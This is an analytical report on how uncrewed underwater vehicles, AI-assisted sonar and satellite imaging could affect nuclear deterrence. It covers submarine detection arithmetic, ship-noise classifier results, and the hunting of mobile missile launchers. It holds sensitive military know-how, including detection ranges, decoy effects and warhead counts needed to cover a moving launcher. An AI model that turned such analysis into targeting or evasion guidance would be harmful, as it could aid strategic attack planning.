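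Larger underwater vehicles can travel farther. Doubling every dimension of a hull gives it eight times the volume for batteries or fuel but only about four times the drag, so its range at a given speed roughly doubles. A larger hull can also carry weapons. The Chinese UUV-300, which the company Poly Technologies exhibited in 2024, is 11.5 metres long and can launch torpedoes. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) lists its claimed range as 834 kilometres at 5 knots, which is under four days of travel.

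Laying mines suits a UUV without a communications link because a human can choose the location beforehand. Attacking ships is harder because the UUV would have to find and identify a moving target, and nobody could reliably call it back. Horowitz expects China's navy to use UUVs for both tasks, as well as for surveillance and attacks on seabed cables and sensor networks. Seif also warns about cables, but his examples are Russian merchant ships that severed cables in the Baltic and similar incidents off Taiwan. Ships can cut cables in shallow water, but a UUV would be harder to detect and could reach cables in deep water.

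### What navies have shown, tested and fielded

China has the largest vehicles. *Armement : la Chine construit un porte-drones géant* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that two designs, 35 to 45 metres long, are in trials off Hainan, based on satellite images analysed by Naval News. It puts the American Orca at a sixth to an eighth of their size. Horowitz gives the Chinese vehicles a diameter of 2 to 3 metres, about the same as the Orca's. A 40-metre hull would have to be about 4 to 6 metres across to be at least six times the Orca's size, so at least one of these estimates is wrong. The claimed range of 18,500 kilometres is also uncertain.

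China's shipbuilding is firmer evidence of its intentions. A Shanghai yard has built a vessel with a cradle on 12 lifting arms that could launch and recover up to four of the giant vehicles at sea. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc gấp rút hoàn thiện 'mẫu hạm tàu ngầm'* reports that satellite images from October 2026 show a second, similar ship, about a third smaller, at a Guangzhou yard. China's navy presumably would not pay for two specialised ships unless it expected to operate the vehicles far from shore.

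Other Chinese vehicles have appeared mainly on parade. In September 2025 Beijing displayed the AJX002, which is 18 to 20 metres long. It probably lays deep-water mines, according to Naval News' *China’s New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan*. Báo Mới relays a press claim that it may use a disposable nuclear reactor and run at over 30 knots for 200 hours, which would take it 6,000 nautical miles. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton saw no clear sign of nuclear power, according to Domino Theory's *Are China’s New Underwater Drones the Future of Naval Warfare*. Horowitz estimates a range of at least 1,000 nautical miles. Sullivan (2026), in *Uncrewed and Undersea*, counts at least five extra-large Chinese models, some in service and others still in development.

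The American Orca, built by Boeing, is 26 metres long with its payload section and about 15 without it. Horowitz lists a range of 12,000 kilometres and a speed of 15 kilometres an hour, so covering the full range would take 33 days. The Orca cannot stay submerged the whole way because its diesel generator needs air. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the programme was at least three years late and $242 million over its original cost estimate. Boeing delivered the first vehicle, for testing, in December 2023.

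Australia moved faster with a smaller vehicle. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) announced a A$1.7 billion purchase of the Ghost Shark, a 12-metre UUV that the American company Anduril developed with Australian government scientists. The contract covers "dozens" of vehicles, maintenance and further development, according to RNZ (2025). If dozens means at least 24, each costs at most about A$71 million, including support. N1's *Otkrivene tri dosad čuvane tajne* reports that the navy received the first in January 2026 and took Ghost Sharks to an exercise with American and British forces off California that October. According to CNA's *Australia's new 'Ghost Shark' submarines to carry aerial drones, sea mines*, the government approved three payloads after secret trials: up to 12 sea mines, equipment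 for special forces, and Altius aerial drones for reconnaissance and attack. The government has not published the trial results.

Israel Aerospace Industries unveiled the BlueWhale in 2023. It is about 11 metres long, and the company advertises an endurance of two to four weeks. It gathers intelligence, partly through a mast with radar and cameras, and can search for submarines and mines. The German navy tested it in the Baltic in 2024.

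Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered UUV with a nuclear warhead, which a submarine carries to sea. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes it as a second-strike weapon for use against coastal targets in the United States after an initial nuclear exchange. Nilsen reports a length of 24 metres and a range of 10,000 kilometres. Horowitz gives the same figure for range in nautical miles, nearly twice as far, which suggests that one account confused the units. At the 60 to 70 knots that the Chinese news site ifeng reports, 10,000 kilometres would take three to four days. A navigation error of 0.5% would by then amount to 50 kilometres. Poseidon therefore needs some way to correct its position, but it does not need to recognise anything, because its coastal targets are fixed.

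President Putin said in October 2025 that a Poseidon had launched from a submarine with its booster and run its reactor "for a certain period of time", which describes a test of parts of the system. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) finds no confirmation that Poseidon exists as a finished, deployable weapon, and notes that a full test would risk an environmental catastrophe if the declared characteristics are true. The Khabarovsk, the first submarine designed to carry Poseidon, began sea trials in August 2026, six years after its planned entry into service. Russian experts cited by ifeng expect the first patrols before 2030.

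| Vehicle | Length | Reported range or endurance | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 12 m | 1,600 km | Fielded; deliveries since January 2026 |
| Orca (US) | 26 m | 12,000 km | Test vehicle delivered in 2023 |
| BlueWhale (Israel) | 11 m | 2–4 weeks | Tested by the German navy in 2024 |
| Two largest designs (China) | 35–45 m | 18,500 km | In sea trials |
| AJX002 (China) | 18–20 m | At least 1,850 km (estimate) | Shown on parade |
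| Poseidon (Russia) | 20–24 m | 10,000 km or more | Partial tests claimed |
| Sub Sea Baby (Ukraine) | Unpublished | Unpublished | One claimed combat strike |

### The strike at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025 Ukraine announced that an underwater drone had struck a submarine in combat for the first time. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU hits russian submarine in Novorossiysk*, Sub Sea Baby drones blew up a Kilo-class submarine worth about $400 million in its Black Sea port and put it out of action. Russia acknowledged the attack but said that "no ship or submarine had been damaged" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *First ever underwater drone strike on Russian submarine carried out by Ukraine*, 2025).

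The explosion is well documented. Reuters matched Ukraine's video to the port's layout, according to TRT World's *Ukraine claims first underwater drone attack on Russian submarine*. The damage to the submarine is disputed. The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Shows Ukrainian Drone Hit Pier, Not Russian Sub* concluded that the blast broke the corner of a pier a few feet from the submarine, but cautioned that the images were not conclusive. By August 2026 the submarine had still not left port, according to Censor.NET's *Defence Forces attack on Novorossiysk*. Eight months in port is consistent with serious damage, since a blast that close could damage the hull without a direct hit, but also with a decision to keep an exposed vessel at its berth.

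The drone's route is more relevant to its autonomy than the damage it caused. Sutton worked out that the drone had to make a sharp turn at the harbour entrance and reach the berth undetected, according to NV's *Analyst explains how Ukrainian underwater drone struck Russian Kilo-class submarine*. This required precise navigation over a short distance. The submarine was moored at a place satellites had photographed, so we can infer little from the strike about whether a UUV can hunt a moving ship.

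### Which limits better software can move

Better software can improve terrain matching, sonar classification and fault handling. It cannot make sound travel faster or carry radio signals through seawater, and it can ease these communication limits only by sending less data. Longer range requires bigger hulls, denser batteries or a reactor. Reliability is largely a mechanical problem, because nobody is on board to fix a leaking seal weeks into a mission.

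Yan Zheping, a UUV specialist at Harbin Engineering University, wrote in a 2026 paper that months of independent operation at high speed would require extremely reliable engineering, advanced energy systems and intelligent control all at once, according to VietTimes' *"Siêu drone" Trung Quốc khiến giới chuyên gia quốc phòng Mỹ*. Yan expects later Chinese vehicles to carry tiny reactors and to communicate by neutrinos, which pass through water almost unhindered but are hard to detect for the same reason. When physicists at the American laboratory Fermilab sent a message by neutrino in 2012, they needed a 170-tonne detector and sent data at 0.1 bits a second.

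An AI company could probably help most by getting an accurate classifier to run on less power, which would leave more of the battery for propulsion. Navies hold most of the sonar recordings needed to train that classifier.

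## Detecting submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Most of this searching protects ships from attack submarines, and a smaller part targets ballistic-missile submarines. Better software could help with both, but it would weaken deterrence only if it let navies find missile submarines and keep finding them.

### What the sensors pick up

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones (hydrophones) to listen without emitting anything. A nuclear submarine makes noise with its propeller and the machinery that turns reactor heat into motion. Pumps and turbines run at steady speeds, so some of the noise falls on a few fixed pitches, which appear as thin lines when a computer plots loudness against pitch. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the hunter has to manoeuvre and take bearings from several positions. In *Undersea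 nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) considers passive sonar on very quiet attack submarines or uncrewed underwater vehicles perhaps the most important near-term sensor threat to missile submarines in defended home waters.

Active sonar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo, and it works even against a silent target. Coatings on the submarine's hull absorb part of the pulse. The submarine also usually detects the sonar first and can steer away, because the pulse only has to reach the submarine, while the echo has to travel back to the sonar. A multistatic system reduces this weakness by placing silent receivers far from the loud source. Aircraft can drop both the source and the receivers as sonobuoys, floating devices that radio the sounds they pick up back to the aircraft.

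A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, and detectors can register it out to about 1,000 metres, so aircraft use it mainly to confirm a contact. Some claim that quantum magnetometers could reach 6 kilometres, which would take 216 times the sensitivity. According to Stefanick, decoys could easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

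A moving submarine leaves turbulence and small temperature changes behind it. These can spread to the surface and alter its ripples, which radar satellites can measure through cloud. Missile submarines on patrol are slow and deep, and in Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, each of these sharply reduced the chance of detection, as did strong wind.

Lidar, which measures reflected laser light, could in principle detect a submarine's hull itself. A satellite in low orbit moves about 7,000 metres a second, so it would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times. At 1 joule a pulse, the laser would need an output of 2 kilowatts, and the satellite would still examine only one line of sea on each pass. Clouds block the light, and cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait ranges from 50% to nearly 80%.

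### The sonar equation

Engineers use the passive sonar equation to estimate whether a sonar will detect a target:

SE = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT

Every term is in decibels (dB). A 10 dB difference is a tenfold difference in power, and a 6 dB difference is roughly fourfold.

- **SL, source level**, is the loudness of the submarine, measured as if from 1 metre away.
- **TL, transmission loss**, is the amount by which the sound weakens on its way to the sonar.
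- **NL, noise level**, is the background sound of ships, waves and animals at the sonar.
- **AG, array gain**, is the amount of that background that the sonar rejects by combining many hydrophones to listen in one direction.
- **DT, detection threshold**, is the ratio of signal to noise that the operator or software needs before declaring a detection, for a chosen detection probability and false-alarm rate.
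- **SE, signal excess**, is what remains. At zero, the sonar detects the target with the chosen probability, usually 50%.

According to Stefanick, one Chinese source claimed a source level of 120 dB for China's Jin-class missile submarine. With an assumed noise level of 70 dB, array gain of 20 dB and detection threshold of 10 dB, SE = 120 − TL − 50 − 10 = 60 − TL, so the sonar can tolerate a loss of 60 dB. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), TL = 20 log₁₀ r, with r in metres, and the loss reaches 60 dB at 1,000 metres.

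If better processing lowers the detection threshold by 6 dB, the sonar can tolerate a loss of 66 dB, which occurs at 2,000 metres. The range doubles from 1,000 metres because 6 dB is a factor of four, and sound at twice the distance has spread over four times the area. The area that a fixed sensor covers also quadruples, from 3.1 to 12.6 square kilometres.

A gain of 6 dB is hard to get. A conventional processor that listens for broadband noise would have to listen 16 times as long, because multiplying its listening time by n lowers its threshold by only 5 log₁₀ n dB. During that time, the submarine moves and the sound paths shift. A trained network may get some of the gain from patterns in the signal that the conventional processor ignores.

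Ocean conditions can also outweigh a 6 dB improvement. Near the Chinese island of Hainan, transmission loss changes by 20 to 30 dB with a small change in direction. Background noise in the deep South China Sea varies a hundredfold, or 20 dB, between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, noise has been rising with ship traffic by about 10 dB a decade, a rate that would cancel a 6 dB improvement in six years.

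Detection range also depends on the submarine's speed. Chinese researchers calculated how far away two American listening systems would detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

| Listening system | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

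By these estimates, covering the strait against slow submarines would take between two and 25 seabed arrays, depending on conditions.

Submarine builders try to lower the source level, the strength of the sound a submarine radiates. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge et al., 2020), a study from the Australian National University, reports that Western submarines became less detectable by sound by "some orders of magnitude" over the Cold War. If that means a hundredfold cut in radiated power, or 20 dB, detection range shrank by a factor of ten, and a 6 dB gain from better signal processing would double the remaining range. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which suggests that even modern sonar may give little warning.

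### How much sea there is to search

A submarine moving at 5 knots can be up to 120 nautical miles away a day after a patrol aircraft briefly detects and then loses it. It could be anywhere in a circle of about 45,000 square nautical miles, or 155,000 square kilometres. Covering that circle would take more than 12,000 sensors, each with a range of 2 kilometres. After two days the area is four times as large.

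Stefanick calculated how long American attack submarines would need to find five missile submarines in Russian or Chinese home waters, using assumptions that favour the hunters. Each missile submarine patrols a known area of 600,000 square kilometres, which two hunters search at 10 kilometres an hour. The hunters detect every submarine within 10 kilometres and never raise a false alarm. Each hunter therefore sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, and the pair covers the area in 63 days.

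Such a search would find any stationary submarine, but a moving one can enter water that the hunters have already covered, so the probability of finding it within t days is about 1 − e^(−t/T). This reaches 95% after roughly 180 days. The chance of finding all five submarines is about 10% within 60 days and 77% within 180 days.

Doubling the detection range helps a moving hunter less than it helps a fixed sensor, because it doubles the width of the strip the hunter searches but quadruples the area of the circle the sensor covers. A gain of 6 dB would therefore cut the search from 180 days to about 90. If the hunters' detection range were 2 kilometres, which is within the Chinese estimate for a towed array and a slow submarine, the search would take about 900 days.

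### Where machine learning enters

The first step in detection where a trained model can be applied is separating a faint signal from noise. A network can learn from recordings what the sea normally sounds like and how a weak tone from machinery wavers as it travels. According to Stefanick, published networks still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the background, and the most successful ones are combined with ocean physics and conventional signal processing.

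Choosing the network's threshold is especially hard over a large area, where sonar software may make a million decisions an hour, nearly all of them about empty water. One false alarm in 10,000 decisions would produce 100 false contacts an hour, and someone would have to investigate each of them.

The next step is to classify the contact, for example as a submarine, a trawler or a whale. Submarines have software that helps to identify targets, but operators still use their eyes and ears for important judgements, such as whether a vessel is friendly, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s*.

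Fusion software combines contacts from many sensors into tracks, which are estimates of where each target is and where it is heading. If each sensor makes its own decision and sends only a short contact report, the system needs little communication but loses signals too weak for any single sensor to detect. If the sensors send raw data, software can add up those weak signals, but the network must carry far more data. False alarms also combine into convincing false tracks. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking algorithm can fail even with unlimited computing power.

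Planning software can choose where to search next by dividing the sea into cells and estimating the probability that the submarine is in each one. When a search of a cell finds nothing, the software lowers that cell's probability, raises the others and allows for the submarine's possible movement. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many plans in simulation and learns from those that succeed, can help choose where to drop the next buoy. How well this works depends on how closely the simulated submarine behaves like a real one.

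### How well networks classify ship noise

Most public research uses recordings of surface ships. The two standard datasets are ShipsEar, with about three hours of recordings from a Spanish port, and DeepShip, with 47 hours from Canadian waters. Researchers cut these recordings into clips a few seconds long, train a network on some clips and test it on others. If clips from one recording end up in both groups, the network can score well by recognising the background noise of that recording instead of the type of ship.

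Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*. Their small network reached 99% accuracy on ShipsEar, but they could not establish which recordings the clips came from. On DeepShip they kept all the clips from each recording in one group, and the same approach reached an F1 score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and both missed ships and wrong labels lower the score. When they tried to reproduce a published 95% result on DeepShip, their version learned its training clips almost perfectly but classified only 62% of the held-out clips correctly.

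*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) found that leakage of this kind is common in public datasets that come already divided into training and test clips. Its own dataset covers 4,218 vessels, none of which appears in more than one group.

More computing alone does not solve the problem. In tests by Soti and colleagues, a network with 71 times as many weights as the small one did no better. More data may help a little. In *ONCship*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) collected 4,521 hours of recordings off western Canada and added part of them to the DeepShip training data. Their best network's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.4%, a smaller change than the variation between training runs. Recordings from the same hydrophones as the test clips helped more than recordings from elsewhere, which suggests that networks partly learn features of the recording site.

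In another test, a network had to identify which of 50 known ships had made a sound. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing, and the correct ship was among its top five choices about 70% of the time. This ability could help submarine hunters link two brief contacts, days apart, to the same vessel.

These tests provide almost no evidence on false alarms, because nearly every clip contains a ship. Only 7.4 hours of Cao and colleagues' recordings have no ship nearby, or about 2,700 ten-second clips. Even if a network raised no false alarms on those clips, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.11% at 95% confidence, which would mean nearly ten false alarms a day from each hydrophone.

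The results also carry over poorly to submarines in the open ocean. The researchers labelled the recordings using ships' radio beacons, which submerged submarines do not broadcast, and chose ships that passed within 2 kilometres. *UA-Bench* (2026) points out that real recordings combine the sound of the ship with the effects of the water, so researchers cannot isolate how a particular sea alters a known sound. A network that works off Vancouver may therefore fail in the Barents Sea.

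Navies publish little about their recordings of real submarines. One exception is a Chinese study of torpedo guidance by the navy's armament department and a state shipbuilder. According to The Star's *China is working on an ultra-fast torpedo powered by AI* (2025), the study's software distinguished submarines from decoys 92.2% of the time on data from classified high-speed torpedo ranges. If it is equally accurate for both and a submarine releases four decoys, about one in four objects it labels as submarines will be a decoy. The test also began with an object already detected nearby, so it did not measure how well the software could search an ocean.

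### AI-directed submarine hunting

The most widely reported Chinese claim is about planning and combining sensor data. In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described a system that combines sonobuoys, underwater sensors, radar and data on water temperature and salinity. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%* reports that the system could reduce a submarine's chance of escape to that level. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that the figure comes from computer simulations, in which the system located the target about 95% of the time. It also reports that the system can respond to zigzagging and decoys. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful, but that a fully integrated system currently seemed an optimistic goal.

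Other Chinese results have similar limits. In a simulation by researchers in Xi'an, rocket-launched torpedoes came within two metres of a submarine two to six minutes after splashing down (Chen, *Chinese scientists work on powerful new ‘submarine killer’*). Researchers at Harbin Engineering University described a sea test of an AI-controlled submarine-hunting UUV, but one journalist suspects that the test's torpedo launch was entirely simulated, according to The War Zone's *China tested an AI-controlled submarine-hunting underwater drone a decade ago*.

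Publication itself may serve a military purpose. *China's Submarine Industrial Base* (Kirchberger, 2023) warns that Beijing advertises breakthroughs to signal strength and routinely uses disinformation about its progress in advanced weapons. The simulated 95% figure is therefore better evidence of what Chinese engineers want to build than of what their aircraft can do.

Australia, Britain and the United States are applying AI to sonobuoys under their defence partnership, AUKUS. Their defence ministers said in a joint statement in December 2023 that the three countries would run common algorithms on systems including the P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from each other's sonobuoys. Shared algorithms could let each air force use data from more buoys and spare its crews from watching every channel. The ministers gave no detection or false-alarm rates.

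### Will the oceans become transparent?

The best-known case for transparency is by Bradbury and colleagues, who concluded that the oceans are at least likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. They expect a dense mesh of satellites, aircraft, UUVs and seabed instruments rather than a single decisive sensor. The mesh would compare its readings with a detailed model of the ocean to find anomalies. It could pick up magnetic, chemical and biological traces as well as sound, and a quieter submarine would still disturb the water and the magnetic field.

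The probabilities come from a 2019 workshop and the participants' reading of the scientific literature. The team started by giving each outcome an even chance, then estimated how strongly each technology would affect the others. They judged it 90% likely, for example, that a state able to build the mesh would make the oceans transparent, and 75% likely that successful counter-detection technology would keep them opaque. When a program combined these judgements, counter-detection lowered the likelihood of transparent oceans only from "very likely" to "likely", but the experts had already given it a weaker effect than the mesh. The study is a careful record of expert opinion, and its conclusion depends heavily on how strong they judged each effect to be.

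*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems that AI agents could attack thousands of times at low cost, because answers are easy to check. Detection methods could then improve much faster than submarines change. Construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. The argument is weakest in its assumption that answers are easy to check. A computer can verify a proof or test an algorithm on stored recordings, but a navy can confirm a new way of detecting submarines only by trying it on real ones at sea.

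The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes "transparent oceans anxiety", the fear that submarines will no longer be able to hide, in the 1970s and 1980s. It calls this fear partly unfalsifiable because nobody can rule out a future invention. The article defines a game-changer by its effect on a state's confidence that its submarines can stay hidden, so even a system that did not work could qualify.

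Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond, mainly because detecting a submarine once is much easier than tracking it. A tracker needs frequent new contacts, few false alarms and working communications, and the submarine's owner can interfere with each of these. A loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine can act as a decoy. Russia's Surrogat, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, can imitate a submarine and lure pursuers away.

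Following one submarine across the open ocean would require a relay of UUVs, each handing over to another when its battery ran low. Even if the vehicles could communicate over 10 kilometres, which would make them easy to hear, the relay would need one every 10 kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 vehicles on station, plus others in transit and under repair.

Disarming an enemy also requires locating all its submarines at once. If an attacker could locate each of ten submarines 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would locate all ten only 35% of the time. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a breakthrough that exposed one submarine might expose every submarine of that class. Supporters of the transparency argument take this possibility most seriously.

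Stefanick's other main argument is that the same technology helps the side that hides. A navy can put sensors in its own waters, connect them to shore by cable and send its own submarines past them to produce labelled training data. If these sensors find the hunter at three times the rate at which the hunter finds the missile submarine, they will find the hunter first three times out of four. AI may also help reduce a submarine's traces. Chinese state media reported that AI made demagnetising a warship 60% more efficient, according to Wong's *PLA Navy drill uses AI to trim warship’s magnetic field*. This does not mean that the magnetic field was 60% weaker.

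The two forecasts overlap less than they appear to. The Australian study by Bradbury and colleagues looks to the 2050s and calls an ocean transparent if sensors can detect large anomalous objects in it, whereas Stefanick looks to roughly 2045 and asks whether an enemy could track a whole fleet throughout a war. For the near term, Stefanick's standard is the better test of whether deterrence survives.

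### What each state could gain or lose

The United States has the most to lose from a breakthrough in detection because it keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does. Its submarines are also the hardest to find. The 14 Ohio-class submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, about ten times the area of the Russian or Chinese patrol areas, so a search would take about ten times as long. *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* (Cote, 2019) puts the cost of the replacement Columbia class at about $128 billion. Critics question whether this spending makes sense if submarines are becoming harder to hide.

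The US Navy has few attack submarines available to hunt enemy submarines. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and about 50 in 2022, and in a war over Taiwan it would need them for other tasks. Software that halved search times would therefore be very valuable.

Russia has around 16 missile submarines and keeps them in defended home waters, or bastions, mainly the Barents and Kara seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. Russian aircraft, ships and seabed sensors can threaten any hunter there. The newest Russian submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. However, since Finland joined NATO, the alliance's territory lies within 200 kilometres of Russia's most sensitive northern bases. Detecting a submarine as it leaves port avoids a long search at sea, so Russia would lose most from better surveillance of its port exits.

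China's fleet is smaller and probably noisier, with at least six Jin-class submarines and one older boat. DW reports that they operate mostly from shallow water near Hainan, where enemy sensors can easily locate them. To reach the deep Pacific, they have to pass through straits that the United States and Japan monitor. Control of Taiwan would give them a direct route. For now, China benefits from sensors near home, and in 2017 state media revealed a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

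China is worse than the United States at detecting submarines. Most scholars consider it far behind Western navies in undersea warfare, though it has begun to address its shortcomings, according to CSIS's *Building Undersea Power*. Kirchberger (2023) told a US congressional commission that Chinese nuclear attack submarines have carried towed listening arrays since the third boat of the Type 093 class. Classification and fusion software could help make up for Chinese crews' inexperience, but China would still have to get those arrays close to American submarines.

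Britain and France each have four ballistic-missile submarines and may have only one at sea at a time. An enemy that trailed that submarine would threaten that country's entire second-strike force at sea. Israel has no ballistic-missile submarines, but analysts widely believe its diesel-electric Dolphin submarines can carry nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Its fleet is also small, so it faces the same risk.

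Australia has no nuclear weapons, but it helps build the sensors used to find submarines. Yeldham argues in *Ocean Transparency and Australia’s Impact on Nuclear Stability* that Australia benefits from leaving Russian and Chinese missile submarines some secrecy, because a government confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to strike first. Such restraint would be hard to practise because the sonobuoys and software that Australian aircraft need to find attack submarines also detect missile submarines.

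## Detecting missiles before and after launch

Russia, China and North Korea keep some of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, heavy vehicles that can leave their garrisons, hide, and fire from many places. To destroy these missiles on the ground, an attacker has to recognise a few vehicles in a very large area before they move again. Once a missile launches, its hot exhaust makes it easy to find, but the defender has about half an hour at most to work out where it is going, what it carries and whether to shoot at it.

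### Searching for launchers

Satellites image the ground with cameras or radar. Cameras give sharper pictures but fail at night and under cloud. A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and builds a picture from the echoes, so it works in darkness and through cloud, but its pictures are grainy and the same truck looks different from another angle. Software cuts each picture into tiles, and a neural network scores each tile for how likely it is to contain a launcher. A score above the threshold raises an alert, which can direct a drone or a higher-resolution satellite to look more closely. Tracking software then tries to link later sightings to the same vehicle.

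Launchers are so rare that even an accurate network raises mostly false alerts. Suppose 20 out of a million image tiles contain a launcher, and the network flags 95% of those 20 and 0.1% of the rest. It would find 19 launchers and wrongly flag about 1,000 other tiles, so only about 1.9% of its alerts would be correct.

A second sensor can remove most of the false alerts. Before any alert, the odds that a given tile holds a launcher are 1 to 50,000. An alert multiplies those odds by 950, the ratio of the 95% detection rate to the 0.1% false-alarm rate, to about 1 to 53. Suppose a radar satellite then examines the flagged tiles and confirms 90% of the real launchers and 1% of the false alerts, with errors independent of the camera's. A confirmation multiplies the odds by another 90, to about 1.7 to 1. About 17 launchers and 10 false alerts remain, so 63% of the remaining alerts are correct,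 but the radar has rejected about two real launchers.

An attacker who must destroy every launcher cannot accept missing those two, and might therefore run the radar over all million tiles and count an alert from either sensor as a detection.

| Rule | Launchers found, of 20 | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% | 36% |
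| Camera and radar must agree | 17 | 10 | 63% | 4% |
| Either one is enough | 19.9 | 11,000 | 0.2% | 90% |

Alerts that require both sensors to agree are worth acting on, but they almost never find the whole missile force. Accepting a detection from either sensor usually finds the whole force but also flags 11,000 empty locations.

The gain from the radar also depends on the two sensors making unrelated mistakes. If 300 of the camera's 1,000 false alerts are trucks of about the right size, and the radar confirms half of those, about 157 false alerts remain and only 10% of all remaining alerts are correct. A good decoy causes such shared mistakes by looking like a launcher to both sensors.

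The size of the country matters as much as the quality of the network. A million tiles, each 128 metres across, cover about 16,000 square kilometres. Covering all of China would take about 586 million tiles and produce 586,000 false alerts on every pass. Analysts can shrink the search by looking only near roads and known bases, which is one reason small countries with few roads are easier to search.

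### From a sighting to a target

An attacker also has to hit a mobile launcher before it moves too far from where it was seen. Suppose a truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts need 10 minutes to process the image, and a long-range missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. By then the truck could be anywhere within 27 kilometres, an area of about 2,200 square kilometres. If one nuclear warhead wrecks launchers within 5 kilometres, the attacker needs about 28 warheads to cover that area. Software that cut the processing to one minute would reduce this to 17, but no software could bring it below 16, because the truck can keep moving during the missile's flight. Confining the truck to a few roads would lower all three numbers.

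The same arithmetic applies to China's DF-31 missile. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, doubted that a proposed American system of radar satellites could track the missile's launchers persistently. He also concluded that their survival was not guaranteed, because the American nuclear arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor tracking, but the attack would be far more destructive.

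A network cannot find a launcher in a tunnel or tell what is inside a sealed missile canister, because the image does not contain that information. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that two Soviet-designed missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, looked identical from the outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors had to measure neutrons to tell them apart. Training a network to find launchers under nets and trees is also difficult, because only a state that has already found some can supply example images.

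The practical record is mixed. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. Reuters reported in June 2018 that the US military was testing a prototype AI system for tracking mobile launchers, and that one pilot project focused on North Korea. The administration had asked Congress for $83 million for one such programme, more than triple its previous budget. Reuters gave no detection rates.

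Israel's air campaign against Iran in June 2025 came closer to a real test. On the fourth day, Israel's military said it had destroyed a third of Iran's launchers. By then, Israeli aircraft could fly over western Iran and watch for launches, a far better position than any attacker would have over Russia or China. Iran still kept firing until the ceasefire eight days later.

The people who hide launchers also adapt. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) treats the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. A detector that works this year gives the other side a reason to buy better decoys, dig more tunnels or move launchers at different times.

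### Following a missile in flight

Launch detection started long before modern AI. In 1970, the United States launched the first of its Defense Support Program satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust against the background of the Earth. Later warning satellites mostly use the same orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where each stays over the same part of the Earth. The US Government Accountability Office's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) says there are relatively few of them, in predictable positions, which makes them valuable targets.

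Software on board newer satellites marks bright spots in the images that could be missiles, links them from one frame to the next to form tracks, and records the position, motion and brightness of each. These tracks are two-dimensional because one satellite measures only the direction to the missile. If a second satellite observes the missile from elsewhere, the distance can be calculated, since the two lines of sight cross at the missile.

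Predicting where an ordinary ballistic missile will land requires physics rather than machine learning. After the engine stops, the missile coasts under gravity, so its position and velocity at that moment determine the rest of its path. For a short flight at the angle that gives the longest range, ignoring air resistance, the range is roughly v²/g, where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A missile moving at 3 kilometres a second would travel about 900 kilometres. Because range depends on the square of the speed, a 1% error in the speed moves the predicted landing point by 2%, or 18 kilometres. Better sensors reduce this error more reliably than better software does.

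Hypersonic weapons are harder to track because they can turn while gliding through the atmosphere, so early measurements are not enough to predict where they will land. They are also dimmer than a rocket under power. The United States therefore wants sensors in low orbit that can track the heat these weapons generate in the air. A machine learning model could estimate which turns are likely, but it would have to be trained on recorded flights, and a state has few recordings of its enemy's glide vehicles.

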